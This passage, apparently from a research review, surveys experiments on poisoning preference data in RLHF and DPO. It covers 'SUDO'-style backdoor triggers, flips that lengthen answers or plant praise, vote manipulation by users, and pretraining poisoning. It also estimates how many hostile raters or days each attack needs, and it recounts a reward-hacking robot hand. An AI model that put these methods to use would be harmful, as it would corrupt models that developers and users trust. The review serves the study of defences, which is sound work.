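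Raters can skew the data without intending to. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under prolonged stress might start to reward different answers. Averaging would remove most of the effect if each person's judgement varied independently around a stable preference, but not if working conditions pushed many people the same way. The paper proposes a way to test this hypothesis but doesn't measure the effect. Ghafouri and colleagues' study of inconsistent raters provides some evidence of a shared bias, because the raters' inconsistency tended towards judging harmful material acceptable. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) accordingly treats the chance of a flip as depending on the prompt and the two answers, instead of assuming one rate for the whole dataset.

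Experiments disagree about how much harm rating errors do when the two answers are close in quality. Gao and colleagues compared random flips with errors that become more likely as the answers get closer in quality, and found similar harm at the same overall error rate. Wu flipped the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps and nearly destroyed the reward signal, while flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left it largely intact. The results may differ because a rater in Gao's experiment could do no worse than guess on a close pair, whereas Wu reversed every one of them. Careless raters mostly guess, so Gao's result is probably the better guide to the harm they do.

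*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) analyzes a simplified version of DPO in which each flipped label shifts the training update by a fixed amount, in a direction set by how the two answers differ. In this model, random flips weaken everything learned from honest ratings by roughly the same fraction. An attacker can do more damage by choosing flips whose shifts point the same way and therefore add up.

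### The argument from image classifiers

People who expect RLHF to survive bad raters sometimes point to image recognition, where a neural network can learn to read handwritten digits from data with twenty random labels for every correct one. The random labels give each of the ten digits about two votes, and the correct label brings the right digit to about three. A comparison has only two possible labels, so the same mixture would split about 11 to 10 in favor of the right answer, which still wins if there is enough data. On this view, bad ratings should make a model only a little worse.

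Critics usually reply that human errors follow patterns. Raters favour what looks good to them, and a model that learns to predict ratings accurately will learn their mistakes too. In a well-known example from 2017, a simulated robot hand trained on human comparisons learned to hover between the camera and a ball so that it seemed to be grasping the ball. More ratings from people watching the same camera would have reinforced this behaviour. Defenders of RLHF answer that the robot had learned everything from scratch, while a language model is first trained on ordinary human text and the drift penalty keeps it close to that starting point.

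Both arguments can be right, because they concern different errors. The comparison with digits holds only when a model can't predict the bad labels from the text, as with a rater who clicks at random. A model can predict the bad labels of a rater who always prefers confident nonsense, or who flips labels only on one subject.

Some of the evidence that training tolerates bad data was also weaker than it seemed. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) re-examined a dataset that earlier researchers had used to show that models could learn mathematics from wrong answers. At least 16% of the "wrong" answers were correct. After Zhu and Kang removed these, a model trained on the rest scored 9% lower on a standard test than one trained on correct answers. They also checked 600 human-written examples of turning questions into database queries,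 and corrected mistakes in 372 of them. Training on the uncorrected versions lowered accuracy by 5% to 12% across five models. These tasks have checkable answers, and a 62% error rate is far higher than a few bad raters could cause, but the result shows that real human mistakes can do lasting damage even when the training method is supposed to tolerate noise.

### The sign error of 2019

In 2019, OpenAI accidentally trained a language model with e at 100%. The model was meant to continue passages from books in a positive, happy tone, and it learned from people's choices among four continuations. The researchers instructed raters to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, whatever its mood. A change to the code then reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured whatever the raters had marked down.

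The researchers wrote that reversing the reward would normally have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the drift penalty. As a result, the model still wrote natural language while optimizing for the lowest ratings. It soon produced only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep while it trained and found out only when the run had finished. They suggested letting any rater halt training, as workers at Toyota can stop a production line by pulling a cord.

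The raters had done their job properly. Careful ratings contain as much information about what people dislike as about what they like, so reversing all of them gave the model an accurate guide to the worst answers. No single rater could reverse a whole dataset, but one who supplied most of the labels on a subject might reverse the ratings there.

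## What small shares of targeted bad ratings do

A rater who wants one particular change needs to corrupt far fewer labels than a rater who wants to make a model worse in general. In experiments published since 2023, researchers have changed which responses a reward model scores higher by corrupting 0.3% to 0.5% of its comparisons. Changing the finished language model usually took between 0.5% and 5%. The same flips scattered at random would hardly matter. According to the formula for random flips, a rate of 0.5% shrinks a score gap from 2.20 to 2.15.

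### Why aimed flips go further

A backdoor is the simplest case. Suppose a rater adds an odd word to the end of harmful requests and always prefers the harmful answer. Honest raters never type this word. Let g be the refusal's lead over the harmful answer on an ordinary prompt, and let t be the change that the word makes to that lead:

```
refusal's lead without the word = g
refusal's lead with the word    = g + t
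```

Honest labels determine g but don't affect t, because no honest comparison contains the word. If 90% of honest raters prefer the refusal, g settles at 2.20. If the hostile rater takes pairs like these, adds the word and reverses every label, the lead with the word settles at -2.20, so t is -4.40. In this simplified model, the number of corrupted comparisons affects how quickly t reaches that value but not the value itself. The share still matters in practice, because a real reward model trains on its data only once or a few times and can't separate the word perfectly from the rest of the prompt, but the hostile rater doesn't have to outvote the honest ones.

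Flipped ratings aimed at the same target also add up, while scattered ones largely cancel out. Two hundred pushes in unrelated directions move a model only about fourteen times as far as one push (the square root of 200).

A rater can exploit the same effects without a secret word by targeting a rare subject or something honest raters care little about, such as answer length. These attacks tend to need more flipped labels because honest labels partly counteract them.

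### A backdoor in the reward model

Rando and Tramèr simulated a malicious rater using Anthropic's harmlessness data and the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Meta's open model. In a random sample of the comparisons, they added the word "SUDO" to the end of each prompt and swapped the labels, so that the more harmful answer became the preferred one. The simulated rater wanted the word to unlock harmful answers to any request, and the model to stay safe without it so that the developers would notice nothing.

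They then tested each reward model on about 2,200 comparisons, with and without the trigger. The figures are the percentages of comparisons in which the reward model scored the safer answer higher.

| Share of comparisons corrupted | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 76.3 |
| 0.5% | 74.5 | 42.5 | 75.0 | 45.1 |
| 1% | 74.6 | 42.3 | 75.8 | 42.0 |
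| 3% | 74.1 | 38.2 | 76.4 | 29.5 |
| 4% | 74.0 | 30.4 | 76.0 | 31.4 |
| 5% | 74.4 | 28.2 | 77.0 | 28.7 |
| 10% | 74.1 | 27.2 | 75.2 | 28.4 |

Completely reversing the smaller reward model's preferences would cut its accuracy on triggered pairs from 73.3% to 26.7%, and poisoning 5% of the comparisons nearly does that. Poisoning 0.5%, or 212 comparisons, makes the model favour the harmful answer in 57.5% of triggered pairs, which removes its preference for safe answers but falls well short of reversing it completely. Without the trigger, accuracy hardly changes at any poisoning rate, so a developer who ran the usual accuracy test would see nothing wrong.

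The details of the attack made only a modest difference. When Rando and Tramèr corrupted only the most harmful conversations, accuracy on triggered prompts was 49.1% at 0.5% poisoning and 29.0% at 3%. Compared with corrupting conversations chosen at random, this was less effective for the attacker at 0.5% but more effective at 3%. Corrupting only conversations about one harmful topic gave similar results. Six other triggers, including a single dollar sign and a row of question marks, also worked on the reward model.

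### From the reward model to the chatbot

Rando and Tramèr next used the corrupted 7B reward models to train language models of both sizes with PPO. They collected answers to 224 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and had an uncorrupted reward model score them. They removed the trigger before scoring so that only the answer could affect the result.

The backdoor appeared in the language models only when 5% of the comparisons were corrupted, ten times the share that had damaged the reward model, and it was stronger at 10%. One prompt asked whether to run over a person who was blocking the user's car. With 4% of the comparisons corrupted, both models still declined when the trigger was present. At 10%, the smaller one answered "Run them over!" Average safety on prompts without the trigger held up throughout.

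The gap arises partly because the language model writes its own answers during PPO. A high score for harmful answers has no effect until the model produces one, and if the reward model scores them only slightly higher than other answers, the extra reward won't outweigh the drift penalty.

The poisoning rate also determines how often the language model is trained on triggered prompts, because the developers reuse the raters' prompts for PPO. At 0.5%, only one prompt in 200 contains the trigger. This frequency probably matters a good deal, because the reward model was nearly as corrupted at 4% as at 5%, yet only the higher rate produced a backdoor.

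Rando and Tramèr found two ways to implant a backdoor with only 3% of the ratings corrupted. One was to run PPO over the prompts twice. This backdoor was weaker than the one from a single pass at 5%, even though the model had trained on more triggered prompts in total, so they concluded that the share of triggered prompts matters more than their number. The other was to corrupt only conversations about murder, which worked well for requests related to murder but poorly for other subjects.

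PPO made the attack harder, but it also made successful backdoors generalize to new prompts and topics. Models that Rando and Tramèr trained only to imitate the corrupted answers did not learn a backdoor that generalized this way, but they did after PPO on the same data.

Rando and Tramèr thought that 5% might be impractical for a real attacker. They made the attack easier by assuming that nobody checks the labels and that PPO uses the same prompts as the reward model. With fresh prompts, the trigger would never appear during PPO. But they also made the attack harder by limiting their simulated rater to conversations that other people had already had with a different model. A real rater could try prompts on the model under attack and keep those that drew harmful answers.

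### Attacks that leave the prompts alone

Many raters can't write prompts. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that the most realistic attacker is a rater who can change only the label, and it presents a method for producing the same reward model with fewer flipped labels than existing attacks. A well-informed attacker could therefore succeed with a smaller share of bad ratings than published experiments used.

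Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, tried to make a language model write longer answers, which would raise costs for customers who pay by length. They flipped 5% of the harmlessness labels in a public dataset of 330,000 comparisons, then trained the original 7B LLaMA with PPO. The model's answers were longer than those of an uncorrupted model on 73% of prompts, and their average length rose from 63 to 86 tokens (words or pieces of words). When the researchers instead picked the flips at random from pairs in which the preferred answer was the shorter one, the model's answers were longer on 57% of prompts.

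The uncorrupted reward model scored the longer answer higher in 41.5% of test pairs, and the corrupted one did so in 50.2%. The attack mainly removed a preference for short answers rather than creating a strong preference for long ones, but the language model still changed noticeably.

The chosen flips made the model slightly less safe. A separate classifier judged 7.4% of the uncorrupted model's answers harmful, compared with 9.9% after the chosen flips and 13.7% after the random ones. Wang and colleagues had avoided flips that would do much damage to safety, to make the attack harder to notice. In another run, they had similar success in getting the model to use exclamation marks, which went from appearing in 1.7% of responses to 76.3%.

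Targeted bad ratings could also make a model give longer answers in response to an ordinary word. Corrupting only comparisons whose question began with "How" made the model give longer answers than the uncorrupted one to 70% of such questions and 54% of other prompts. The effect spread to other prompts because "How" is also common in honest data.

The main weakness of this evidence is that Wang and colleagues searched the entire dataset for ratings to flip, which an ordinary rater could not do. At a flip rate of 1%, choosing the ratings carefully was no longer clearly more effective than choosing them at random.

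In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) flipped labels to make a reward model favour or reject a particular answer. On a safety dataset of 30,000 comparisons, they succeeded every time by flipping 0.3% of the labels, or about 90, even though they chose to promote the answers that a reward model trained on unaltered labels ranked lowest and demote those it ranked highest. They then trained language models against corrupted reward models and measured how often the language models chose a randomly picked target answer. This happened less than 1% of the time without an attack, 93% of the time with 1% of labels flipped, and 99% of the time with 5% flipped.

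These shares are much smaller than Rando and Tramèr needed, partly because of the dataset. According to Wu and colleagues, it has a fairly small set of prompts and answers, so many comparisons involve near copies of the target, and flipping any of them helps the attack. The same attacks were much weaker on two of three simulated robots, where they succeeded only a little more than half the time even with 10% of labels flipped. A large and varied collection of conversations would probably contain fewer near copies of any given answer. Computing costs also limited Wu and colleagues to a single run on the language model, so the difference between 93% and 99% may be partly luck.

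### Raters who can supply answers

Projects that ask people to write ideal answers give them another kind of access to the training data. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added comparisons to two public datasets to make a model praise or criticise a chosen subject, such as Coca-Cola, Pfizer or refugees. In most of these comparisons, the preferred answer mentioned the subject and expressed the desired attitude towards it. The added comparisons made up 1% of a dataset drawn from Reddit and 4.6% of Anthropic's helpfulness data.

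The researchers trained with best-of-N sampling instead of PPO. In each round, an 11-billion-parameter language model wrote 32 answers to every prompt, the reward model picked the best, and the researchers trained the language model to imitate the picks. After three rounds, they counted an attack as successful if at least 10% of the top-ranked answers mentioned the subject with the right attitude and that share had been rising. Of 24 attacks, 18 succeeded. In ten of the twelve attempts to spread praise, the model mentioned the subject in at least 95% of its answers, often where it was irrelevant, which any user would notice. Criticism was harder to spread, and in five cases the final share was 3% or less.

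The headline figure of 1% makes the attack look slightly more effective than it was, because the planted answers also went into the supervised fine-tuning data, where they made up 5.1% of the examples for the Reddit dataset. Baumgärtner and colleagues estimated that an attacker who could reach only the reward model would probably succeed only if the language model already mentioned the subject in more than about 5% of its answers. Rando and Tramèr's simulated rater faced the same obstacle.

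In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) consider an ordinary user who can only chat with a language model and rate its answers. Because the answers vary from one attempt to the next, the user can keep prompting until the model produces the desired falsehood and then vote for it. After training on the votes, the model repeated invented facts to other users, wrote less secure code and gave out false financial news.

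### Training without a reward model

DPO removes the stage that protected Rando and Tramèr's language models. It trains the language model directly on the raters' labels, so a flipped label affects the model even if the model hasn't first generated a harmful answer by chance. The effect also doesn't depend on how well a separate reward model has generalised.

*Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) repeated the backdoor experiment with DPO on the same harmlessness data, using three models with about seven billion parameters each. It reports that corrupting 0.5% of the comparisons was enough to implant the backdoor, whereas PPO required at least 4%.

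That contrast is easy to misread, because the 0.5% applies only to comparisons that the researchers had chosen for their influence on training. They had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of triggered answers from 1 to 5. These are the average ratings for Llama 2 after five passes over the data:

| Share of comparisons corrupted | Chosen at random | Chosen for influence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.3 | 2.3 |
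| 0.5% | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| 1% | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| 4% | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| 5% | 2.9 | 4.3 |

Flipping 0.5% of the ratings, carefully chosen, had as much effect as flipping 4% at random. This took several training passes. After two, the model's rating was 2.1 with the chosen flips at 0.5% and 2.0 with the random ones. A longer version of the paper, *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024), states that DPO was no more vulnerable than PPO to random flips. Both were corrupted when around 4% to 5% of the ratings were flipped at random.

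Pathmanathan and colleagues found the influential comparisons by first training a model on the complete honest dataset. A rater could hardly do that, and using a different model to guess which comparisons are influential would not help much, because the most influential 0.5% for Mistral and Gemma overlapped by only 22%, and Llama 2's had almost nothing in common with either. The figure of 4% to 5% is therefore more relevant to an ordinary rater than 0.5%.

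Carefully choosing which ratings to corrupt seems to help an attacker more against DPO than against PPO. Against PPO, Rando and Tramèr gained little by picking the most harmful conversations. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that training in two stages, first the reward model and then the language model, makes this kind of selection less effective. That is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

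The researchers also flipped labels without changing any prompts, to measure how much the trigger contributes. Making the model harmful in general required flipping about 25% of the comparisons when they were chosen carefully, or about 50% when they were chosen at random. Without a trigger, honest labels on the same kinds of prompt counteract the corrupted ones.

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) derived mathematical bounds on how many comparisons an attacker must add to force a chosen behaviour through a reward model or through DPO, in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*. According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, their result shows that the attacker may have to add a large number.

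### How the effect grows with the share

The experiments so far used a handful of models. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) ran the same attacks on 21 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, mostly using DPO. In one attack, they corrupted 3% of Anthropic's comparisons to make the model mention Tesla, Trump, Starbucks or immigration when a prompt ended with "What do you think?" The effect depended heavily on the model. On average, the attack raised the frequency of mentions by 82 percentage points in Qwen-1.5-14B and by less than one point in Yi-1.5-9B.

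Larger models were not reliably safer. The average rise was 8 points in the smallest Qwen-2.5 model and 78 in the largest, but in Llama 2 it was 67 points at 7B and 12 at 13B. Fu and colleagues suggest that differences in training data and architecture explain much of this, but their experiment couldn't separate the causes.

For three of the models, they also varied the poisoning rate from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the frequency rose roughly in a straight line. For Llama-3-8B and Tesla, the fitted line is

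```
log(frequency) = 143.37 × r - 7.41
```

where r is the share of comparisons corrupted, so that 1% is 0.01. The model mentions Tesla in about 0.06% of answers with no poisoning, 0.25% at a rate of 1%, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. Each extra percentage point multiplies the frequency by about four.

Fu and colleagues take this relation to mean that even a minimal amount of corrupted data can have a substantial effect. Their equation suggests a milder effect, at least in this case. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the frequency is only about 15% higher than with no poisoning, which nobody would notice in something so rare. Most of the damage comes from the last two percentage points of poisoning. The line also doesn't hold everywhere. For the same model with Trump as the target, it predicts an impossible frequency of more than 100% at a rate of 3%.

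The trigger mattered more than the model's size. "What do you think?" raised Llama-3-8B's mentions of Tesla by 6 percentage points and "please" raised them by 7, but "SUDO" raised them by 97. Words that don't fit their surroundings worked best. This would be expected if data from honest raters dilute a trigger's effect, because honest raters often type "please" and almost never type "SUDO". A malicious rater therefore has to choose between a trigger that works well and one that looks innocent.

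In the other main attack, Fu and colleagues corrupted 5% of a second dataset to make answers worse in one respect when the trigger was present. Helpfulness scores fell by 21 to 58 points, while honesty scores fell by at most 12. The team also trained models to become unhelpful when the prompt gave the current year as 2024 or 2025, but not 2022 or 2023. The models were also unhelpful when the prompt gave the year as 2026 or 2027, although no training prompt had mentioned those years.

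### Corrupting more than one stage

A person who rates answers in one project may write example answers in another, and two hostile people may work on different training stages without knowing of each other. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested such combinations on Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3. They counted how often the models complied with harmful requests containing the trigger "I need an honest answer, no games".

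The researchers first corrupted the supervised fine-tuning data, which included 4,500 refusals. Replacing 2% of the refusals with harmful answers made the model comply with more than 90% of requests containing the trigger. Training on honest ratings with either DPO or PPO then reduced the compliance rate to nearly zero, so the backdoor seemed to be gone.

Flipping 1.5% of the DPO comparisons made the smallest Qwen3 model comply with 92.8% of triggered requests. Flipping 1% and also corrupting 0.5% of the refusals raised that to 100%. Sanderson and colleagues count both attacks as corrupting 1.5% of the data in total, but the percentages refer to datasets of different sizes, so the combined attack needed only about 450 bad examples, against roughly 640 for the flips alone.

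With PPO, neither attack worked by itself. Flipping 5% of the reward model's comparisons produced almost no compliance when the fine-tuning data were uncorrupted. When the researchers had also corrupted 2% of the refusals, the larger models usually complied when the trigger was present, but the smallest one did not. The corrupted refusals seem to have taught the language model harmful answers that it would rarely have written otherwise, and the reward model then kept it from unlearning them.

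This result seems to conflict with Rando and Tramèr's. Their models learned a backdoor at 5%, but the corrupted answers had also been used in supervised fine-tuning. They report that the attack works without corrupting that stage, whereas Sanderson and colleagues found that it doesn't. The triggers may explain the difference, since an ordinary English sentence is probably harder to plant than "SUDO". Until someone compares the two attacks directly, 5% is best read as the share that worked when the same rater's labels reached both training stages.

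The order of training matters too. Sanderson and colleagues found that a round of honest DPO between corrupted fine-tuning and corrupted PPO largely suppressed the backdoor, but a backdoor planted during the DPO round survived into PPO.

### The smallest shares that worked

The last column gives the lowest share of bad ratings reported to work, though the studies define success differently. Several tested only one or two shares, so smaller ones may also work.

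| Study | Model | Training method | Aim | Smallest effective share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Llama 2, 7B and 13B | Reward model only | Prefer harmful answers after a trigger | 0.5% |
| Rando and Tramèr | Llama 2, 7B and 13B | PPO | Give harmful answers after a trigger | 5%, or 3% with a second pass or a single topic |
| Wang and colleagues | LLaMA, 7B | PPO | Write longer answers | 5% in the main test |
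| Wu and colleagues | LLaMA, 7B | Reward model only | Promote or demote one answer | 0.3% |
| Wu and colleagues | LLaMA, 7B | RLHF | Promote one answer | 1% |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | FLAN-T5, 11B | Best-of-N | Praise or criticise a chosen subject | 1% or 4.6% added, depending on the dataset |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma, 7B | DPO | Give harmful answers after a trigger | 0.5% chosen for influence, 4% to 5% at random |
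| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Mistral, 7B | DPO | Give harmful answers without a trigger | About 25% chosen for influence |
| Fu and colleagues | 21 models, 0.5B to 14B | Mostly DPO | Mention a name, or become less helpful, after a trigger | 3% and 5%, the fixed rates in the main tests |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Qwen3, 1.7B | DPO | Give harmful answers after a trigger | 1.5%, or 1% with 0.5% of refusals also corrupted |
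| Sanderson and colleagues | Llama-3 8B and larger Qwen3 models | PPO | Give harmful answers after a trigger | None up to 5% alone; 5% worked with 2% of refusals also corrupted |

### What carries over to the models of 2026

None of these models has more than 14 billion parameters, and some were poor chatbots even before anyone corrupted them. Rando and Tramèr's uncorrupted model answered the question about running someone over with "Sorry, what?" The leading models of 2026 are far more capable, and nobody has published a comparable experiment on one. Size alone probably won't protect them, given Fu and colleagues' mixed results, but a model that refuses more consistently might be harder to corrupt.

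The attackers in these experiments also knew more than most raters would. Several could search the whole dataset, and those in the experiments by Pathmanathan and colleagues could train a model on it first. The researchers mostly corrupted a finished dataset and trained on it once, with nobody checking the labels. At an AI lab, later rounds of rating should help against visible effects such as longer answers or constant praise for Coca-Cola, but would do little against a backdoor, since honest raters don't type the trigger.

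Another difference is that comparisons now supply only part of the training signal. Sanderson and colleagues point out that when a fixed rule scores the answers, such as checking the solution to a mathematics problem, there are no rater labels to flip. But *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that a small amount of corrupted training data can plant a backdoor in this kind of training too, causing a model to drop its safety behaviour when the trigger appears. The risk there comes from whoever supplies the tasks, and data companies hire people to write those as well.

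The experiments are good evidence that a few consistent bad labels can teach a model something that honest labels don't correct, since this happened with several training methods and many models. The percentages are much less certain to apply to other datasets, because most of the researchers varied the share of bad labels in a dataset of fixed size. Their results don't settle whether an attacker would need ten times as many bad comparisons if there were ten times as many honest ones.

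## How many raters a given share of labels means

Corrupting 5% of a project's labels could take one person or five hundred, depending on the size of the project and how its managers divide the work. In Rando and Tramèr's dataset of about 42,500 comparisons, the 5% that gave the finished chatbot a backdoor is about 2,130 labels, and the 0.5% that damaged only the reward model is 212.

### From labels to working days

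Suppose a rater judges 100 comparisons in an eight-hour day, or about one every five minutes. The table shows how long a hostile rater working alone would need to corrupt each share of the labels in that dataset and in a dataset of a million comparisons.

| Comparisons in the dataset | Share corrupted | Labels | Days for one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42,500 | 0.5% | 212 | 2 |
| 42,500 | 5% | 2,130 | 21 |
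| 1,000,000 | 0.5% | 5,000 | 50 |
| 1,000,000 | 5% | 50,000 | 500 |

Twenty-one days is three weeks without a day off, and 500 days is about two years of full-time work. The pace of 100 a day is an assumption. Long conversations take more time, and a rater who labels without reading could go several times faster.

The last two rows also assume that the project lasts long enough. If 300 people rate a million comparisons at this pace, they finish in 33 days and each supplies about 3,300 labels, or 0.33%. With ten thousand people, the work takes one day and each person supplies 100 labels, or 0.01%, so a lone saboteur would run out of comparisons long before reaching 5,000.

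When every rater does the same amount of work, the share of corrupted labels equals the share of hostile raters, whatever the size of the dataset. Corrupting 5% of the labels takes one hostile rater in a team of 20, 15 in a team of 300, and 500 in a project with ten thousand people. Corrupting 0.5% takes one in a team of 200, two in a team of 300, and 50 in a project with ten thousand. These figures assume that only one rater labels each comparison, as in the data that Rando and Tramèr used.

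### Unequal workloads and specialist subjects

Work is rarely divided so evenly. Suppose 100 people rate the 42,500 comparisons and the 20 busiest do 80% of the work. Each of those 20 supplies 4% of the labels, while each of the other 80 supplies 0.25%. Two of the busiest raters could together corrupt 8% of the labels, but it would take 20 of the others to corrupt 5%.

If a platform lets people take as many tasks as they like, a saboteur can choose to do more than most raters. At 30 seconds per comparison, they could flip 960 labels in an eight-hour day and reach 2,130 in just over two days, though managers might notice the speed. One person with several accounts also counts as several raters.

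Fewer people can rate specialist subjects, so each rater supplies a larger share of the labels. Suppose 1% of a million comparisons are about contract law, and the company has five lawyers to rate them. Each lawyer labels 2,000 comparisons, which takes 20 days. A lawyer who flips every label corrupts 0.2% of the dataset but 20% of the contract-law labels. That cuts the score gap on a 90-to-10 preference from 2.20 to 1.05, by the formula for random flips. If three of the five lawyers did the same, the reward model would learn to prefer the worse answers on contract law, unless honest labels on related subjects corrected it.

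Not every attack on a narrow subject takes this little work. When Rando and Tramèr limited their backdoor to conversations about murder, they still had to poison 3% of the whole dataset to get it into the chatbot. That is about 1,280 comparisons, or 13 days of work.

### Share or number

If an attack needs the same number of bad labels no matter how large the dataset is, one person could carry it out on any project. The best evidence that the number stays fixed comes from pretraining, which uses text gathered mostly from the web.

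For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. Models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger from 250 documents, but not from 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so the share fell more than twentyfold without weakening the attack.

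Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning, where they trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the backdoor worked, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. This result is closer to a rater's situation, and they point out that companies often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors. But the clean data they added were harmless instructions. They always used as many honest refusals as poisoned answers, so the examples that most directly opposed the harmful behaviour never outnumbered the poisoned ones. A real project that collected a hundred times more data would normally collect more refusals too.

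The number also depends on what the attacker wants. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to make a model that operates a computer run a malicious command when its input contained a rare string of characters. They poisoned only the pretraining text, then put a four-billion-parameter model through clean fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 20% of test prompts. With 0.0005% poisoned (2,500 documents), it did so on 1.4%. These results show that the figure of 250 doesn't hold for every attack, but they come from single training runs on the same amount of text, so they can't separate the effect of the poisoned share from that of the number of poisoned documents.

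Most experiments on preference data can't separate the effect of share from that of number either. Rando and Tramèr base their case for share on one comparison, in which one pass of PPO at 5%, with about 2,130 triggered prompts, gave a stronger backdoor than two passes at 3%, with about 2,550. But the two passes used the same 1,280 or so prompts twice rather than 2,550 different ones, so the result is weak evidence about larger datasets.

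### What one user's votes can do

Hillel and colleagues varied the amount of honest feedback separately. Their attacker is a user who asks the chatbot to flip a coin and give a true statement for heads and a false one for tails, then votes for the false one. The trick also works on stronger models such as GPT-5, which gave the false statement in 43% of trials. For training, the researchers simulated the votes and mixed them with an existing set of ordinary feedback. They mostly used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a method related to DPO that learns from a thumbs up or down on a single response instead of from pairs of responses.

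In one test, the false statements were financial headlines, such as one reporting a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index. Before the attack, a seven-billion-parameter model chose the false headline in 34% of multiple-choice questions. After training on 100 poisoned votes and 10,000 honest ones, it did so in 73%. One user casting 100 votes a day could supply the poisoned votes in a day. Adding more poisoned votes strengthened the attack, while adding honest ones did little to weaken it. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned votes all push the model in the same direction, while honest feedback is "largely orthogonal" to them, so it does little to help or oppose the attack.

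This is the best evidence that one person's votes could matter on a very large project, but it mostly concerns multiple-choice questions. In another test, 200 poisoned votes among 2,000 raised the model's belief in an invented animal called a wag from 5% to 65% when it had to choose between two statements. When the researchers simply asked what a wag was, the model gave its original answer, even when 40% of the votes were poisoned. It gave false answers to open questions only when 5,000 of 10,000 votes were poisoned, a share no single user could supply on a popular chatbot, and even then only 16% of the time.

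It was easier to make the model write insecure code. With 200 poisoned votes, 60% of the model's solutions to open coding problems switched off a check that protects internet connections. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to strengthen a tendency the model already has than to overturn what it has learned.

They also tried DPO and reported effects of about 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. They described these effects as comparable to KTO's, but the figures appear to differ.

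### Why preference training may differ from pretraining

In pretraining, the attacker writes the exact text that the model learns to reproduce. A rater only marks one answer as better than another, and a model can learn that preference without learning to write the answer. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the comparisons used to train a Qwen model with DPO. After training, the model preferred the attacker's answer in 99.6% of the poisoned comparisons, up from 1.3%, but it gave such answers to only some new prompts. This is probably because DPO widens the gap between the two answers' probabilities, which it can do without making the preferred answer likely.

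The share also matters during PPO, because developers may draw only some of the prompts the raters wrote. Suppose a rater plants 212 triggered prompts and the developers draw 42,500 prompts for PPO. If the raters wrote 42,500 prompts in all, PPO uses every triggered prompt. If they wrote a million, PPO uses only about nine of the triggered prompts, so the language model hardly ever gets a reward for responding to the trigger.

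Whether an attacker needs a certain share of the labels or a fixed number probably depends mostly on whether honest labels counteract the attack. If an attacker flips labels on ordinary questions about car theft, a larger dataset brings more honest labels on car theft, so the attacker has to flip more labels to maintain the same share. More honest labels don't counteract an attack that uses a secret word. In a single pass of DPO, the model gets the same number of training steps on comparisons containing the word however many other comparisons there are. A fixed number might therefore be enough, as Souly and colleagues found in fine-tuning, but none of the experiments described here tested this for DPO by planting the same comparisons in datasets of very different sizes.

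### The fewest flips that could work

Mathematical results give minimum numbers for simplified models. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai study log-linear DPO. In this model, a fixed set of numerical features describes each prompt and answer, and training adjusts only the weights on those features. An answer's probability is proportional to e raised to the weighted sum of the features.

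The gradient is the list of slopes showing how the loss changes with each weight. Training finishes when all the slopes are zero. In the locked car example, an honest label pulled with a strength of 0.12 and a flipped one with a strength of 0.88. The two pull in opposite directions, and their strengths always add up to one, so a flip shifts the gradient by the same vector whatever the current weights are:

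```
shift from one flip = β · (features of chosen answer - features of rejected answer)
```

Here "chosen" and "rejected" refer to the honest label. Each answer's feature vector has a length of at most 1, so the difference between two such vectors has a length of at most 2, and flipping one label can shift the gradient by at most 2β.

Now suppose an attacker wants training to end at a particular target model. Let g be the gradient that the honest dataset produces at that target. The flips must cancel g exactly, which gives

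```
number of flips ≥ ||g|| / (2β)
```

where ||g|| is the length of g. This is a minimum, and the real number may be much higher. Sometimes no set of flips will work, because the attacker can use only the comparisons that are already in the dataset. Finding the smallest set that does work is also computationally hard in general.

The loss is a sum over comparisons, so if a developer collects more honest data of the same kind, g grows roughly in proportion. For this kind of attack, the minimum number of labels to flip therefore grows with the dataset, while the minimum share stays about the same. Suppose β is 0.1 and the honest comparisons contribute an average gradient of length 0.002 at the target. The attacker then has to flip at least 1% of the labels, which is 425 in a dataset of 42,500 or 10,000 in a dataset of a million. At 100 labels a day, that would take about four days for the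 smaller dataset and 100 days for the larger one.

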